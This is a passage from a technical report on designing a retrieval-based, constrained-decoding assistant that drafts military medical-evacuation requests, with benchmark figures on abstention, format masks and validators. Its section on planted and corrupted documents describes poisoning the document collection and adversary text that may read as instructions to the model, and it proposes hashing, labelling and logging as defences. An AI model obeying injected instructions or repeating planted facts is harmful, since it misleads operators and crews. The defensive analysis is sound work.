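Code outside the model can enforce part of the restriction. Cao (2023), in *Learn to Refuse*, started with an empty knowledge base and filled it with individual facts. The model could decline a question by itself, and the software also refused unless

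$$\min_{j} \frac{S_j}{C_j} < \alpha$$

where $S_j$ is the distance between the question and retrieved fact $j$, $C_j$ is the confidence in that fact (1 if a person has verified it), and $\alpha$ is a limit that people set. The model can't override this refusal. But distance measures whether a fact is on the right subject, so a question about evacuation by sea might pass because of a fact about evacuation by road.

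### When documents contradict what the model learned

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes static facts from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on point of view. Codes and time limits in doctrine are temporal facts. A model trained before December 2025 can't have learned the Joint Trauma System's current guideline, but it may well have learned an earlier one.

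Models often follow the document in such cases, but not consistently. *MillStone* (2025) summarizes tests in which models readily accepted outside evidence but preferred evidence that agreed with what they learned in training. Larger models also favored passages later in the prompt. Testers should therefore repeat some questions with the passages in a different order.

Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and removed the answer from the rest. With the same instruction to abstain, the models now answered 41.6% of the questions. About 63% of those answers repeated the planted error, and only 3% were correct.

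A unit wants the model to follow the document when doctrine has changed but not when a report is false, and it may be impossible to tell the two cases apart from the text alone. Setiawan also tried having the model abstain when its answer from the passages differed from its answer from memory. This cut the rate from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it discarded many correct answers. With doctrine, such a check would also tend to block answers just after a rule had changed, when operators most need them.

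### What abstention does to the error rate

Suppose the search finds the right passage 95% of the time, and the model uses it correctly 92% of the time. The share of answers that are both grounded in the holdings and right is

$$0.95 \times 0.92 = 0.874$$

or about 87%. Of 1,000 questions, 874 get a good answer. In another 50 the search misses the passage, and in 76 the model has the passage but misuses it.

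The next table shows how abstention changes the remaining 126. The second row uses the best refusal rate that Miao and colleagues measured. The last two rows add a citation checker with the higher and lower catch rates from the tests above, assuming it also blocks 5% of good answers.

| System | Good answers | Bad answers | No answer | Bad share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 874 | 126 | 0 | 12.6% |
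| Abstains on 42.7% of search misses | 874 | 105 | 21 | 10.7% |
| Abstains on every search miss | 874 | 76 | 50 | 8.0% |
| The same, with a checker that catches 37% of misused passages | 830 | 48 | 122 | 5.5% |
| The same, with a checker that catches 87.5% | 830 | 10 | 160 | 1.1% |

Even if the model declined every time the search missed, 76 bad answers would remain, because in those cases the passages are sufficient and there is no obvious reason for the model to decline. Reducing that number takes a better model or a check on the finished answer. With the stronger checker, the operator has to look up 160 answers by hand, 44 of which would have been fine.

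If testers counted only correct answers, they would not know that some had no support in the holdings. If the model never abstained and answered 35% to 62% of the 50 search misses correctly from memory, its accuracy would be about 90%.

Joren and colleagues tried a more flexible rule for when to answer, which combined the model's confidence with another model's judgment of whether the passages were sufficient. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. An operator could move the threshold to get fewer errors, but also fewer answers. The rule still allows confident answers from insufficient passages, so an assistant restricted to vetted documents would need to block such answers separately.

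The 95% in the example is realistic for search, but the 92% may be optimistic. Solopova and colleagues gave six open models the right passages for 250 questions. The best, Llama-3.3-70B, gave flawed answers to 28% of factual questions, 38% of comparisons, 47% of questions that required inference and 70% of questions about risk. If 28% of answers are flawed, the product in the example falls from 87% to 68%.

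However, "flawed" includes minor problems, and only about 9% of the answers were clearly unfaithful to the passages. The sample also seems to have had only about 11 questions about risk, so the 70% could be off by more than 25 percentage points. The general pattern is still plausible, and it favors bounded tasks that involve reporting what a document states over tasks that involve inferring what it implies.

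### Error rates of closed collections

In the best-known early test, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025) put more than 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in spring 2024. They judged separately whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed a source's support. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, although their makers had advertised that retrieval nearly eliminated the problem.

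Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the company's own lawyers. It hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, which searched cases and statutes, but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. The smaller collection therefore made the tool less useful but no more reliable. Westlaw's tool had the highest hallucination rate and the longest answers, which left more room for a false statement. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study appears to cover older versions of these products.

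A newer legal test had better results, but neither company took part. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that on 210 questions, three specialized tools scored 79% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT 80% and lawyers 71%. The specialized tools scored higher for the quality of their sources, at 76% against ChatGPT's 70%. Access to curated collections seems to have improved the citations more than the answers.

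*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested AI tools on documents that the user supplies. Google's NotebookLM, which searches those documents and cites them, hallucinated in 2 of 15 responses, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. With so few responses, the difference could easily be due to chance.

No armed force appears to have published comparable error rates for a retrieval system on its own documents. The 415 security reports are probably the nearest public substitute, but their publishers wrote them for open circulation, and they are tidier than field reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of work on public-source intelligence, requires every claim to be traceable, confidence levels to be accurate, disagreements between sources to be visible and an analyst to review the product. The survey found no system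 that fully met this standard.

### Doctrine is authoritative, and intelligence may be false

Approval means something different for each kind of document. A rule in doctrine is the right answer because the responsible authority has adopted it. An intelligence report can pass every check on its origin and handling and still be false, because the source lied or made a mistake. Many NATO forces grade reports with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of the information. An assistant that searches both kinds of holdings needs different rules for each:

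| | Doctrine | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of approval | The authority has adopted the rule | Someone has vetted and graded the report |
| Two documents disagree | A written order of precedence decides | The answer presents both, with dates and grades |
| An older document | Leave it out once a newer one replaces it | Keep it if it still matters, and give its date |
| Wording of the answer | "The guideline requires ..." | "One source reported ..." |
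| Nothing found | The holdings contain no rule | Nobody reported it, though it may still be true |

The last row matters for line 6 of the evacuation request. A search that finds no report of enemy troops near the pick-up site does not justify entering N.

**Superseded doctrine.** *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes a case in the US Army where an AI-generated question for a doctrine test came from an outdated manual. The user noticed only because they were an expert on the subject. Lexis+ AI made the same kind of mistake when it presented as current law a legal standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

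The simplest way to keep superseded documents out of answers is to remove them before the search, using records of each document's date and what replaced it. Instructing the model to prefer recent sources is less reliable, because it may overlook the instruction or never receive the newer passage. Filtering is harder when an amendment replaces one paragraph of a manual and leaves the rest in force, because someone then has to track changes by paragraph.

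Filtering by date doesn't help when two current documents conflict, as the Joint Trauma System's list and the Ranger handbook do on the line 8 code for a British soldier. People have to set the order of precedence, and code should apply it. Magesh and colleagues found that legal tools had trouble with this kind of hierarchy, and one even gave an answer in which a state court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law.

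**Conflicting intelligence.** Analysts need to know when reports disagree, but models often don't mention it. In tests by Miao and colleagues, the best model recognized 44.3% of the contradictions between passages, and GPT-4.1 recognized 18.5%. Explicit instructions helped all 13 models with this task, so they are worth including. In *EvidentialRAG* (2026), the software also records each passage's origin, uncertainty and conflicts with other passages, so that the user can see why an answer is uncertain.

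When documents disagree, counting the passages on each side is a poor way to decide which is right. Three reports that a bridge is intact may all repeat one observer's account, while a single report that it has collapsed may be based on a recent photograph. The software can take this into account only if the document collection records the source of the information in each report.

US intelligence products also must meet Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires objectivity and traceability to sources. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* lists how to verify a model's compliance as an open research question. A citation checker can help with traceability, but it can't show that the cited report is true.

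### Access by user

Before each search, software should exclude documents that the user isn't cleared to see, because a model can repeat anything in its prompt, even when instructed to keep part of it secret. Retrieval has an advantage over fine-tuning here because a search filter can check each user's permissions every time. A team that trains a model on a secret document can't reliably limit that knowledge to some of the model's users.

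Filtering documents by each user's access also makes the system harder to test. Two people can ask the same question and get different answers, and the one with less access may not see a report that contradicts the others. Testers therefore have to measure error rates separately for each level of access. The assistant can state which collections it searched, but sometimes even a hint that a hidden document exists would disclose too much.

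The answer also needs a classification. Code can give it the highest marking of any passage in the prompt, which is a safe minimum for most purposes. Facts that are harmless individually can be more sensitive in combination, so a person still has to review new kinds of product. Saved answers and logs need the same access rules as the documents they came from.

### Planted and corrupted documents

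Someone who can alter the document collection can change the answers without touching the model. When Fasolino altered retrieved passages, the model missed more of the questions it had previously answered correctly: less than 1% with no altered passages, 36% with one and 72% with three. The questions were about well-known people and places, and the model could answer many of them correctly from memory, but it had instructions to trust the passages. Restricting a model strictly to the collection makes it more important to protect the documents from tampering.

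Abstention does not reliably indicate tampering. More than half of the answers that repeated an altered fact also stated that the information was insufficient, so an operator could still accept the false fact. The model also abstained when the passages were merely irrelevant, so a rise in abstentions could come from tampering or from a poor search.

As in any important archive, few people should be able to change the documents, and a second person should approve each change. When someone approves a document, software can store a cryptographic hash of each passage, a short code that changes if the text does. Just before a passage enters the prompt, the software should recompute its hash and compare it with the stored one, because the passage could change after the search.

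A matching hash shows only that the text is the approved version. It doesn't help if a false report passed vetting. Intelligence holdings also contain text that adversaries wrote, such as captured documents and intercepted messages, and some of it may look like instructions to the model. Software can label retrieved passages as material to read rather than commands to follow, but this only reduces the risk that the model will follow them, so the assistant shouldn't have tools that can send messages or change records. It should also log which passages went into each answer. If a report later turns out to be false, the unit can find every answer that used it and warn the people who received them.

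## Forcing outputs into a fixed format

A model may write a sentence of advice where the coordination center's software expects a single letter, even with the right passage in its prompt. Training can only make such errors rare, but constrained decoding prevents them by blocking every token that would break the schema.

The effect of a forced format on the content of the answer is less obvious, and two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other. One reports that a forced format nearly halved a model's accuracy on a calendar task. The other proves that, under certain conditions, forcing the format can't lower expected accuracy. A team can check whether its own system meets those conditions.

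### From schema to mask

Here is part of a schema for line 6, written in JSON, a common format for passing data between programs:

```
"required": ["security_evidence", "security"],
"properties": {
  "security_evidence": {"type": "string"},
  "security": {"enum": ["N", "P", "E", "X", "not stated", "unknown"]}
}
```

The evidence field takes free text, for the speaker's words about enemy activity, and the security field takes one of six values. Before the model runs, software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow any unfinished output. It then does the following for each token:

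1. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens could still lead to a complete, valid output.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. Engineers call this filter a mask.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token. This division is called renormalization.

If token $i$ has probability $p_i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

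$$q_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j m_j\,p_j$$

$Z$ is the share of the model's original probability that falls on permitted tokens. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass.

Suppose the model must give a patient's precedence for line 3. It puts a probability of 0.50 on code A (urgent), 0.20 on code B (urgent-surgical) and 0.30 on text that the schema doesn't allow, such as an explanation. The feasible mass is 0.70.

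| Next token | Before the mask | Calculation | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.70 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Disallowed text | 0.30 | blocked | 0 |

The mask removes the explanation but leaves A two and a half times as likely as B. In the earlier example for line 6, the model gave N 64% and P 24%. All four codes were permitted, so a mask would not change any of the probabilities, and N would still be the most likely output even if P was the right answer.

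Values that take several tokens can behave less predictably. Suppose the schema uses the words "urgent" and "priority" instead of letters. Without a mask, the model would write "urgent" 40% of the time, "priority" 5% and "precedence not given" 55%. If "priority" and "precedence" both start with the token "pr", the mask allows that token with its full 60% probability, then allows only "priority" as the continuation. The system therefore writes "priority" 60% of the time, although without the mask it would write "urgent" eight times as often as "priority". Codes that take a single token avoid this problem.

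The extra computing time depends heavily on the software. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) timed two widely used programs. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took an average of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema, depending on the model, and usually slowed generation by 9% to 13%. A unit that uses one fixed form can compile its schema in advance. But *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that constrained runs took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as ordinary ones on grade-school mathematics problems. A team should therefore time the whole system on the device it will use.

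### When no permitted value is true

Now suppose the speaker never gives a precedence, as with the man with the broken wrist. The model puts 0.60 on "not stated", 0.25 on C (priority) and 0.15 on A. If the schema has no "not stated" value, the feasible mass is only 0.40:

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| "Not stated" | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| A | 0.15 | 0.375 |

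At a temperature of zero, the system would write "not stated" every time without the mask, but with the mask it writes C every time. The operator sees an ordinary-looking request for evacuation within four hours, and nothing in the output shows that the model gave "not stated" a higher probability than C. A team that runs its own model could log the feasible mass at each value and send low ones to the operator, but adding the missing value would be simpler.

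Asking for a fixed format can have the same effect even without a mask. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but not the replies themselves, then asked how people had reacted. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction.

| Model | In prose | In a form with an "insufficient evidence" option | In a form without one |
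|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight smaller open models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 could recognize that the evidence was missing, and it reported this whenever the format included an option to do so. Without that option, it invented an answer in all 40 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did better without the option, mainly because it refused to fill in the form, breaking the format in 39 of 53 runs. Enforcing the format with a mask would have prevented those refusals.

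Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the type of field. Given customer support tickets with no call transcript, GPT-5.5 picked a customer mood from a fixed list in all 20 runs, but it never invented a quote, because it could write "no quote available" in a free-text field. The evacuation form consists mostly of fixed lists, so a model filling it in is especially likely to invent answers.

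Adding an "insufficient evidence" option is necessary but may not be enough. Usman also ran five open models, none trained on the task, with a mask that permitted this answer. In about 200 runs, none of them used it for the mood of the replies. A small evacuation model will probably need both the option in its schema and training examples that use it.

Some instructions make the problem worse. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models extract data from images, tells the model to enter the first value on the list if it can't find a required value and the schema gives no default. On the evacuation form, a model following this instruction would enter A (urgent) in line 3 and N (no enemy troops) in line 6.

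Minimum list lengths cause a related error, in which models list more items than a document contains. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open models to list items such as requests or medications from 558 real documents, many of which contained fewer items than the schema's minimum. With no minimum, 34.5% of the lists were too long. The share rose to 55.4% when the prompt showed a minimum, and to 90.1% when a mask enforced it. Allowing "N/A" as an entry under the mask lowered the share to 51.0%.

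Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, such as an email's sign-off, so about half of those added when a minimum was shown would pass a check that each entry appears in the source. A schema for evacuation requests might well require at least one patient, since a request without patients makes no sense. But if a message mentions no patient, the model may then list someone else in the message, such as the caller, as a patient.

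### Valid outputs with wrong values

An output that fits the required format can easily be wrong, even when the source contains every answer. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. The top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, followed the schema 99.3% of the time but got the whole output right only 46.9% of the time. The best model on ordinary text got 83.0% of individual values exactly right, while the best on meeting transcripts got 23.7%.

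The strict scoring counts "United States" as wrong if the answer key has "American", and counts a correct list as wrong if its order differs. Radio messages are also much shorter than meetings, and the form's letter codes have no synonyms, so the error rate on evacuation requests could be far lower. But the transcripts in this test were accurate, whereas speech-recognition software would add errors.

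A mask can improve content when the error is one of form. Chavan ran five small models on 14 tasks. The share of valid outputs ranged from 79% to 100% across the models without masks, and was 100% for all five with them. Two models had written prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. With a mask, they wrote the right numbers.

Masking did not remove other errors. One model was asked to search the web and then send an email, but it requested only the search, with or without a mask. The mask did not prevent this because the schema permitted a list with one action. Another model included both actions under a mask, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." That output passed the format check and got full marks on a test that checked only for the required parts.

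A dashboard that tracks only the share of valid outputs would show none of these errors. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends reporting validity and correctness separately, as the five measures for the evacuation model do.

### The constraint tax

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found that forcing a format can introduce errors as well as leave existing ones in place. In the main experiment, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights each attempted 1,000 problems covering arithmetic, logic, letter puzzles, tracking who holds an object, and calendar-tool requests. In one version the prompt asked for JSON, and in another a mask enforced a schema with room only for the final answer. A separate experiment had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries.

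| | Main tests: format requested | Main tests: format enforced | Calendar: format requested | Calendar: format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% | – | – |
| Right answer in a valid output | 12.0% | 11.0% | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Valid but wrong, as a share of all outputs | 49.5% | 88.9% | 8.5% | 52.0% |

In the main tests, accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Most of the difference was correct answers that the models had written in malformed JSON, which a strict program would have rejected anyway. If only valid outputs count, accuracy fell only slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%.

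That average combines large changes in opposite directions. The two Qwen models lost 6.1 and 12.6 points, while SmolLM2-1.7B gained about 16, partly because fewer than half of its outputs were valid without the mask. The slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B lost 15.3 points.

The mask also changed the type of error. Nearly nine in ten outputs were now well formed but wrong, which made the mistakes harder to see. Some of these outputs replaced malformed ones that were also wrong, so the models had not become that much less capable.

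The calendar result is more striking because every output was valid in both versions. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points, and 102 of the 104 errors with the mask were only in the duration. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute meeting with the right date, time, person and topic. A similar error in an evacuation request might change the number of patients, and the coordination center would have no reason to question it.

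### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove what looks like the opposite. Let $y^*$ be the right answer, made up of tokens $s_1 \dots s_n$, and let $x$ be the prompt together with any reasoning the model has already written. If the mask permits every token of the right answer, its probability under the mask is

$$P_{\text{mask}}(y^* \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(s_t \mid x, s_1 \dots s_{t-1})}{Z_t} = \frac{P(y^* \mid x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n} \ge P(y^* \mid x)$$

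where $Z_t$ is the feasible mass at step $t$. No $Z_t$ can be greater than 1, so dividing by them can't make the probability smaller. In the precedence example, if A is right, its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.71.

The proof compares runs with the same prompt, required format and reasoning, and it assumes that the schema permits the right answer. That assumption is false in the broken-wrist example, where the right answer is "not stated" and the schema doesn't include it, so the model's probability of being right falls from 0.60 to zero.

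Nguyen and colleagues also tested ten open models with and without masks. Some masks enforced only the format, and others also ruled out impossible answers. The largest gain from ruling out impossible answers was 17.4 percentage points, on a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four words. Llama 3 8B, reasoning freely before giving its answer in JSON, got 53.6% right both without a mask and with one that enforced only the JSON format. When the mask also required the answer to have exactly four letters, the score rose to 71.0%.

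The four-letter rule helped because the model sometimes miscopied its own conclusion. In one case its reasoning listed the letters o, y, a and a, but it wrote "oya". The rule made it add the missing letter. For line 1, a rule that requires 8 or 10 digits could likewise help if the model dropped a digit from a complete grid reference. But if static had drowned out two digits, the same rule would make the model invent them, unless the schema also permitted "unknown".

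Some of the other gains depend on how strictly testers score the format. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on grade-school mathematics, mostly because almost none of its unmasked answers passed the JSON check. Models in these tests often failed such checks because they put correct JSON inside the markers that websites use to display code. A few lines of code can remove these markers. In one test in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, all of GPT-4o's outputs failed a JSON check because of the markers, although 95.7% contained the right answer.

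This explains much of the apparent conflict in the main results. Ray's figure of 19.7% counts right answers in malformed outputs, so the mask seems to reduce the number of right answers. It seems to increase that number in the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who count such answers as wrong. When scoring, a team should treat malformed outputs the way the receiving software will.

### Where the calendar errors came from

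Scoring can't explain the calendar result, because all 200 outputs were valid before the mask was applied. At a temperature of zero, blocking other tokens doesn't change the output if the grammar permits the model's most likely token at every step.

With an identical prompt and a grammar that accepted all 200 original outputs, the masked run should therefore have reproduced them, including the 183 correct ones, but it got only 96 right. A higher temperature doesn't explain the loss, since the proof also covers random sampling, and a gap of 43.5 percentage points on 200 requests is far too large to be chance. Something besides the blocking of invalid tokens must have changed.

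Ray prints a single prompt for the calendar task. It requests JSON and names the tool but omits field names such as "duration_minutes" and "start_time". The schema requires those exact names and forbids any others. A model with 1.5 billion weights is unlikely to guess them all correctly 200 times in a row, so the unmasked runs probably had fuller instructions. If the masked runs used only the printed prompt, the model had different information in the two sets of runs.

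The printed prompt gives the duration first, but the schema lists it after the date and start time. A JSON validator ignores field order and would accept an output with the duration first, but constrained decoding software usually enforces the schema's order and would block it. The model would then have to write the duration straight after the digits of a start time, which might explain why nearly all the errors were in the duration field.

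**Spacing.** Validators also ignore spaces and line breaks, but a grammar may permit only one layout. If the model normally writes a space before a number and the grammar forbids that space, the model has to continue from text it wouldn't usually write.

A fault in the decoding program could directly change the answers. In Ray's main tests, SmolLM2's accuracy under the same schema differed between two decoding programs, one of which needed a patch before it worked on the hardware.

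Ray does not state the temperature or confirm that both versions used the same prompt, so the cause remains uncertain, though a difference in prompts seems most likely. The result is still a useful warning, because a team that switches on a mask usually changes several of these things at once, and a wrong duration does the same damage whatever caused it.

A team can find the cause on its own system with fairly little work. It can first save the valid outputs from an unmasked run and feed them to the decoder's grammar one token at a time. If the grammar rejects any, the point of rejection will show whether order or spacing is the cause. If it accepts them all, the team can rerun the same prompts with the mask at a temperature of zero. Rounding can change a few results where tokens are nearly tied, but any other difference points to the software.

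### Reason first, constrain last

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran the same prompts with and without a mask to separate the prompt's effect from the mask's. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points compared with a free answer, and enforcing the format with the mask lowered it by another 1.6 points.

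The further loss is consistent with the proof because Lee and colleagues gave credit for right answers even in malformed outputs, and their masks applied to the reasoning as well as the answer, whereas the proof holds the reasoning fixed. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when it had to reason inside a masked XML format. It wrote much shorter outputs, including "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. The same model did fine with masked JSON.

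Three newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing when the prompt merely asked for a format. The loss therefore seems to depend on the model, and a current model may not have it. Lee and colleagues also expect smaller effects on simple extraction tasks. Most lines of the evacuation form are simple extraction, but line 6 and the precedence in line 3 need more interpretation.

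The usual remedy is to let the model work out its answer in free text, then apply the mask only while it writes the formatted answer. Reddy and colleagues, two of whom work at Lockheed Martin, give the example of a model solving 3(2x − 1) = 81. When it had to put its answer straight into JSON, it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. It correctly answered 14 after drafting in free text. On grade-school mathematics, this method raised a 1-billion-weight model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%.

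Reddy and colleagues attribute the gain to a higher feasible mass, the probability the model gives to tokens the format allows. A model that would naturally begin with "The answer is" gives a low probability to the opening bracket that JSON requires, and a draft makes the bracket and the rest of the format more likely. But a draft also lets the model calculate before it answers, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

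Other tests support the same order. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in 2. Letting the models reason privately before a single formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11. In a smaller test by Ray, accuracy was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a field for reasons before the answer, and 40.7% when the model solved the problem before any mask was applied.

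Writing the draft takes extra time, which matters on a slow field device. The task's boundary also doesn't allow the draft in the output, so the software should log it but keep it off the operator's screen. A wrong draft will usually lead to a wrong form.

Letting a model reason first doesn't fix a bad schema either. Barali and Paudel found that when the schema showed a minimum length, reasoning first raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of padded lists from about 45% to over 80%. In nearly nine out of ten of those cases, the model's reasoning text included a statement that the document had too few items, but the model still padded the list.

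### Designing the evacuation schema

The schema for the evacuation request needs to let the model decline to fill it in at two levels. For the message as a whole, the first field should record whether the model is drafting a request or handing the message over. If the schema requires all nine lines, the model has to turn even a question about ammunition into a casualty request, and the mask overrides any refusal it learned in training.

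Each line also needs both "not stated", for a fact that nobody gave, and "unknown", for words that were garbled. The operator may have to ask the medic for a missing fact but can replay the recording to check garbled words. Neither value should mean the same as an empty field. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from documents, separates a value, an explicit blank and a missing field, so testers can tell whether a model left out a fact or invented one. On line 9, where a blank normally means no contamination, the model should write "not stated" if nobody mentioned contamination and let the operator decide whether to send a blank.

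The fields should follow the order of the work, because the model can use a field's contents only after writing them. The schema for line 6 therefore puts the evidence field before the code. For Dagger Two, the model would first copy "Took fire from the treeline an hour ago, quiet since" and then choose P. If the code came first, the model would have to choose before picking out the evidence, then find words to support its choice. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that putting the reasons before or after the answer can change some models' answers, though it studied models that work with images.

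For lines 3 and 5, the model could list each patient, recording the speaker's words, a precedence and whether the patient can sit. Ordinary code would then count the patients for each line. The list should have no minimum length. Rules that compare fields, such as one requiring the totals in lines 3 and 5 to agree, are easier to enforce on the finished output.

The wording of a field name can matter as much as its position, since the name becomes part of the text the model continues from. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) changed only the name of one field, from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 81.3% to 89.1% for one model and fell from 60.5% to 48.5% for another. A name like "enemy_troops_at_site" is probably better than "line_6", especially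 since the letter E means something different in lines 3, 6 and 8, but a team has to test the names on its own model.

The prompt and the schema should use the same values. In a small test by Nguyen and colleagues, the prompt asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask permitted only other words, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4%, even though the permitted words could express the right answer. An evacuation team could cause a similar loss by updating the codes in the schema but not in the prompt.

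Line 1 can have a separate schema for every message. Ordinary code can find each sequence of 8 or 10 digits in the transcript and make those sequences, "not stated" and "unknown" the only permitted values. As with the label-only student, this stops the model from inventing a grid reference. The code has to handle spoken numbers such as "four five one two" correctly, or it will exclude the right answer before the model fills in the form.

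Finally, the software needs a plan for unfinished outputs. A mask ensures that each token is permitted, but the model can still hit its length limit before it completes the form. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, only 88.4% of one small model's masked JSON answers to mathematics problems were readable, possibly because long reasoning used up the available space. If an evacuation draft stops after line 5, the software should send it to the operator with the original message rather than fill in the remaining lines with defaults.

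## Checking outputs with rules and guard classifiers

Constrained decoding can guarantee that a draft request has the required fields and valid codes, but a draft that puts the pick-up site in the wrong country can still fit the schema. A check on the finished draft can catch some of these errors by comparing the lines with each other and with outside information, such as a map or a list of units. A team can write the check in ordinary code, as a validator, or train a guard classifier to judge the draft.

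### Where the check sits

The check runs after the model finishes a draft and before the draft reaches the operator's screen or any other software. It can respond in four ways:

| Response | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The draft meets every condition | The operator sees an ordinary draft |
| Reject | The draft is unusable | The software cannot read it, so the operator gets the recording and a blank form |
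| Repair | Only one correction is possible | The code removes the space from "4512 7783" |
| Send to a person | Anything else looks wrong | The operator sees line 2 highlighted because the call sign is not on the current list |

Automatic repairs can hide errors. For example, if two lines give different numbers of patients, the code can't determine which is wrong, so it shouldn't change one to match the other.

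Only some problems should delay a launch. A training table from the e-learning company Allogy gives the reason for each line of the form. The crew needs the equipment in line 4 on board before takeoff but uses the radio frequency in line 2 on the way. A doubtful hoist code is therefore a better reason to hold a helicopter than a doubtful frequency, which the coordination center can correct during the flight.

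### A validator for the evacuation request

Suppose the unit operates in a square 10 kilometers on each side, within a single 100-kilometer map square. In an eight-digit grid reference, the first four digits give the distance east and the last four the distance north, both in tens of meters. The core of the validator could look like this:

```
problems = []
if not (4000 <= east <= 4999 and 7000 <= north <= 7999):
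    problems.append("Line 1: site outside the operating area")
if call_sign not in current_call_signs:
    problems.append("Line 2: call sign not on the list")
if sum(by_precedence.values()) != sum(by_type.values()):
    problems.append("Lines 3 and 5: patient totals differ")
```

The last rule works because lines 3 and 5 count the same patients, line 3 by precedence and line 5 by type. The correct draft for Dagger Two has one urgent-surgical patient and one "not stated" in line 3, and one litter patient and one walking patient in line 5. Both totals are two, so the draft passes. If the code counted only patients with a precedence letter, it would wrongly flag the draft.

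The rule catches the error if a model counts the walking man twice in line 5. But if ordinary code fills in both lines from one list of patients, the totals will nearly always agree, even when the list is wrong. In that case, the validator should compare the number of patients on the list with the number the speaker gave, "two casualties".

The area rule catches a wrong grid reference only if it falls outside the operating area. If the model writes 4512 2783 instead of 4512 7783, the site moves 50 kilometers south, and the validator flags it. If the model swaps two digits and writes 4152 7783, the site moves 3.6 kilometers west but stays inside the operating area, so the draft passes every rule and the crew flies to the wrong place.

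With eight digits and nine wrong values for each, there are 72 possible single-digit errors. The area rule catches the 18 that change a tens-of-kilometers digit and misses the other 54, including 18 that move the site by 1 to 9 kilometers.

The schema for each message can limit line 1 to digits from the transcript. This would prevent the swap if the model made it, but not if the medic or the speech-recognition software did. To catch those errors, the operator has to read the grid reference back over the radio.

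### Trying again after a failed check

Software can also return a rejected output to the model with the reason and ask for another attempt. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Of its 100 initial plans, 40 were valid. After a rule-based validator reported the errors and GPT-4 revised its plans, 88 were valid.

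The experiment also tested GPT-4 as the judge in place of the validator. GPT-4 caught only 7 of 45 invalid plans and wrongly rejected 1 of 55 valid ones. Current models are much better judges, but a team still has to measure their error rates, whereas the validator's result follows directly from the rules of the task.

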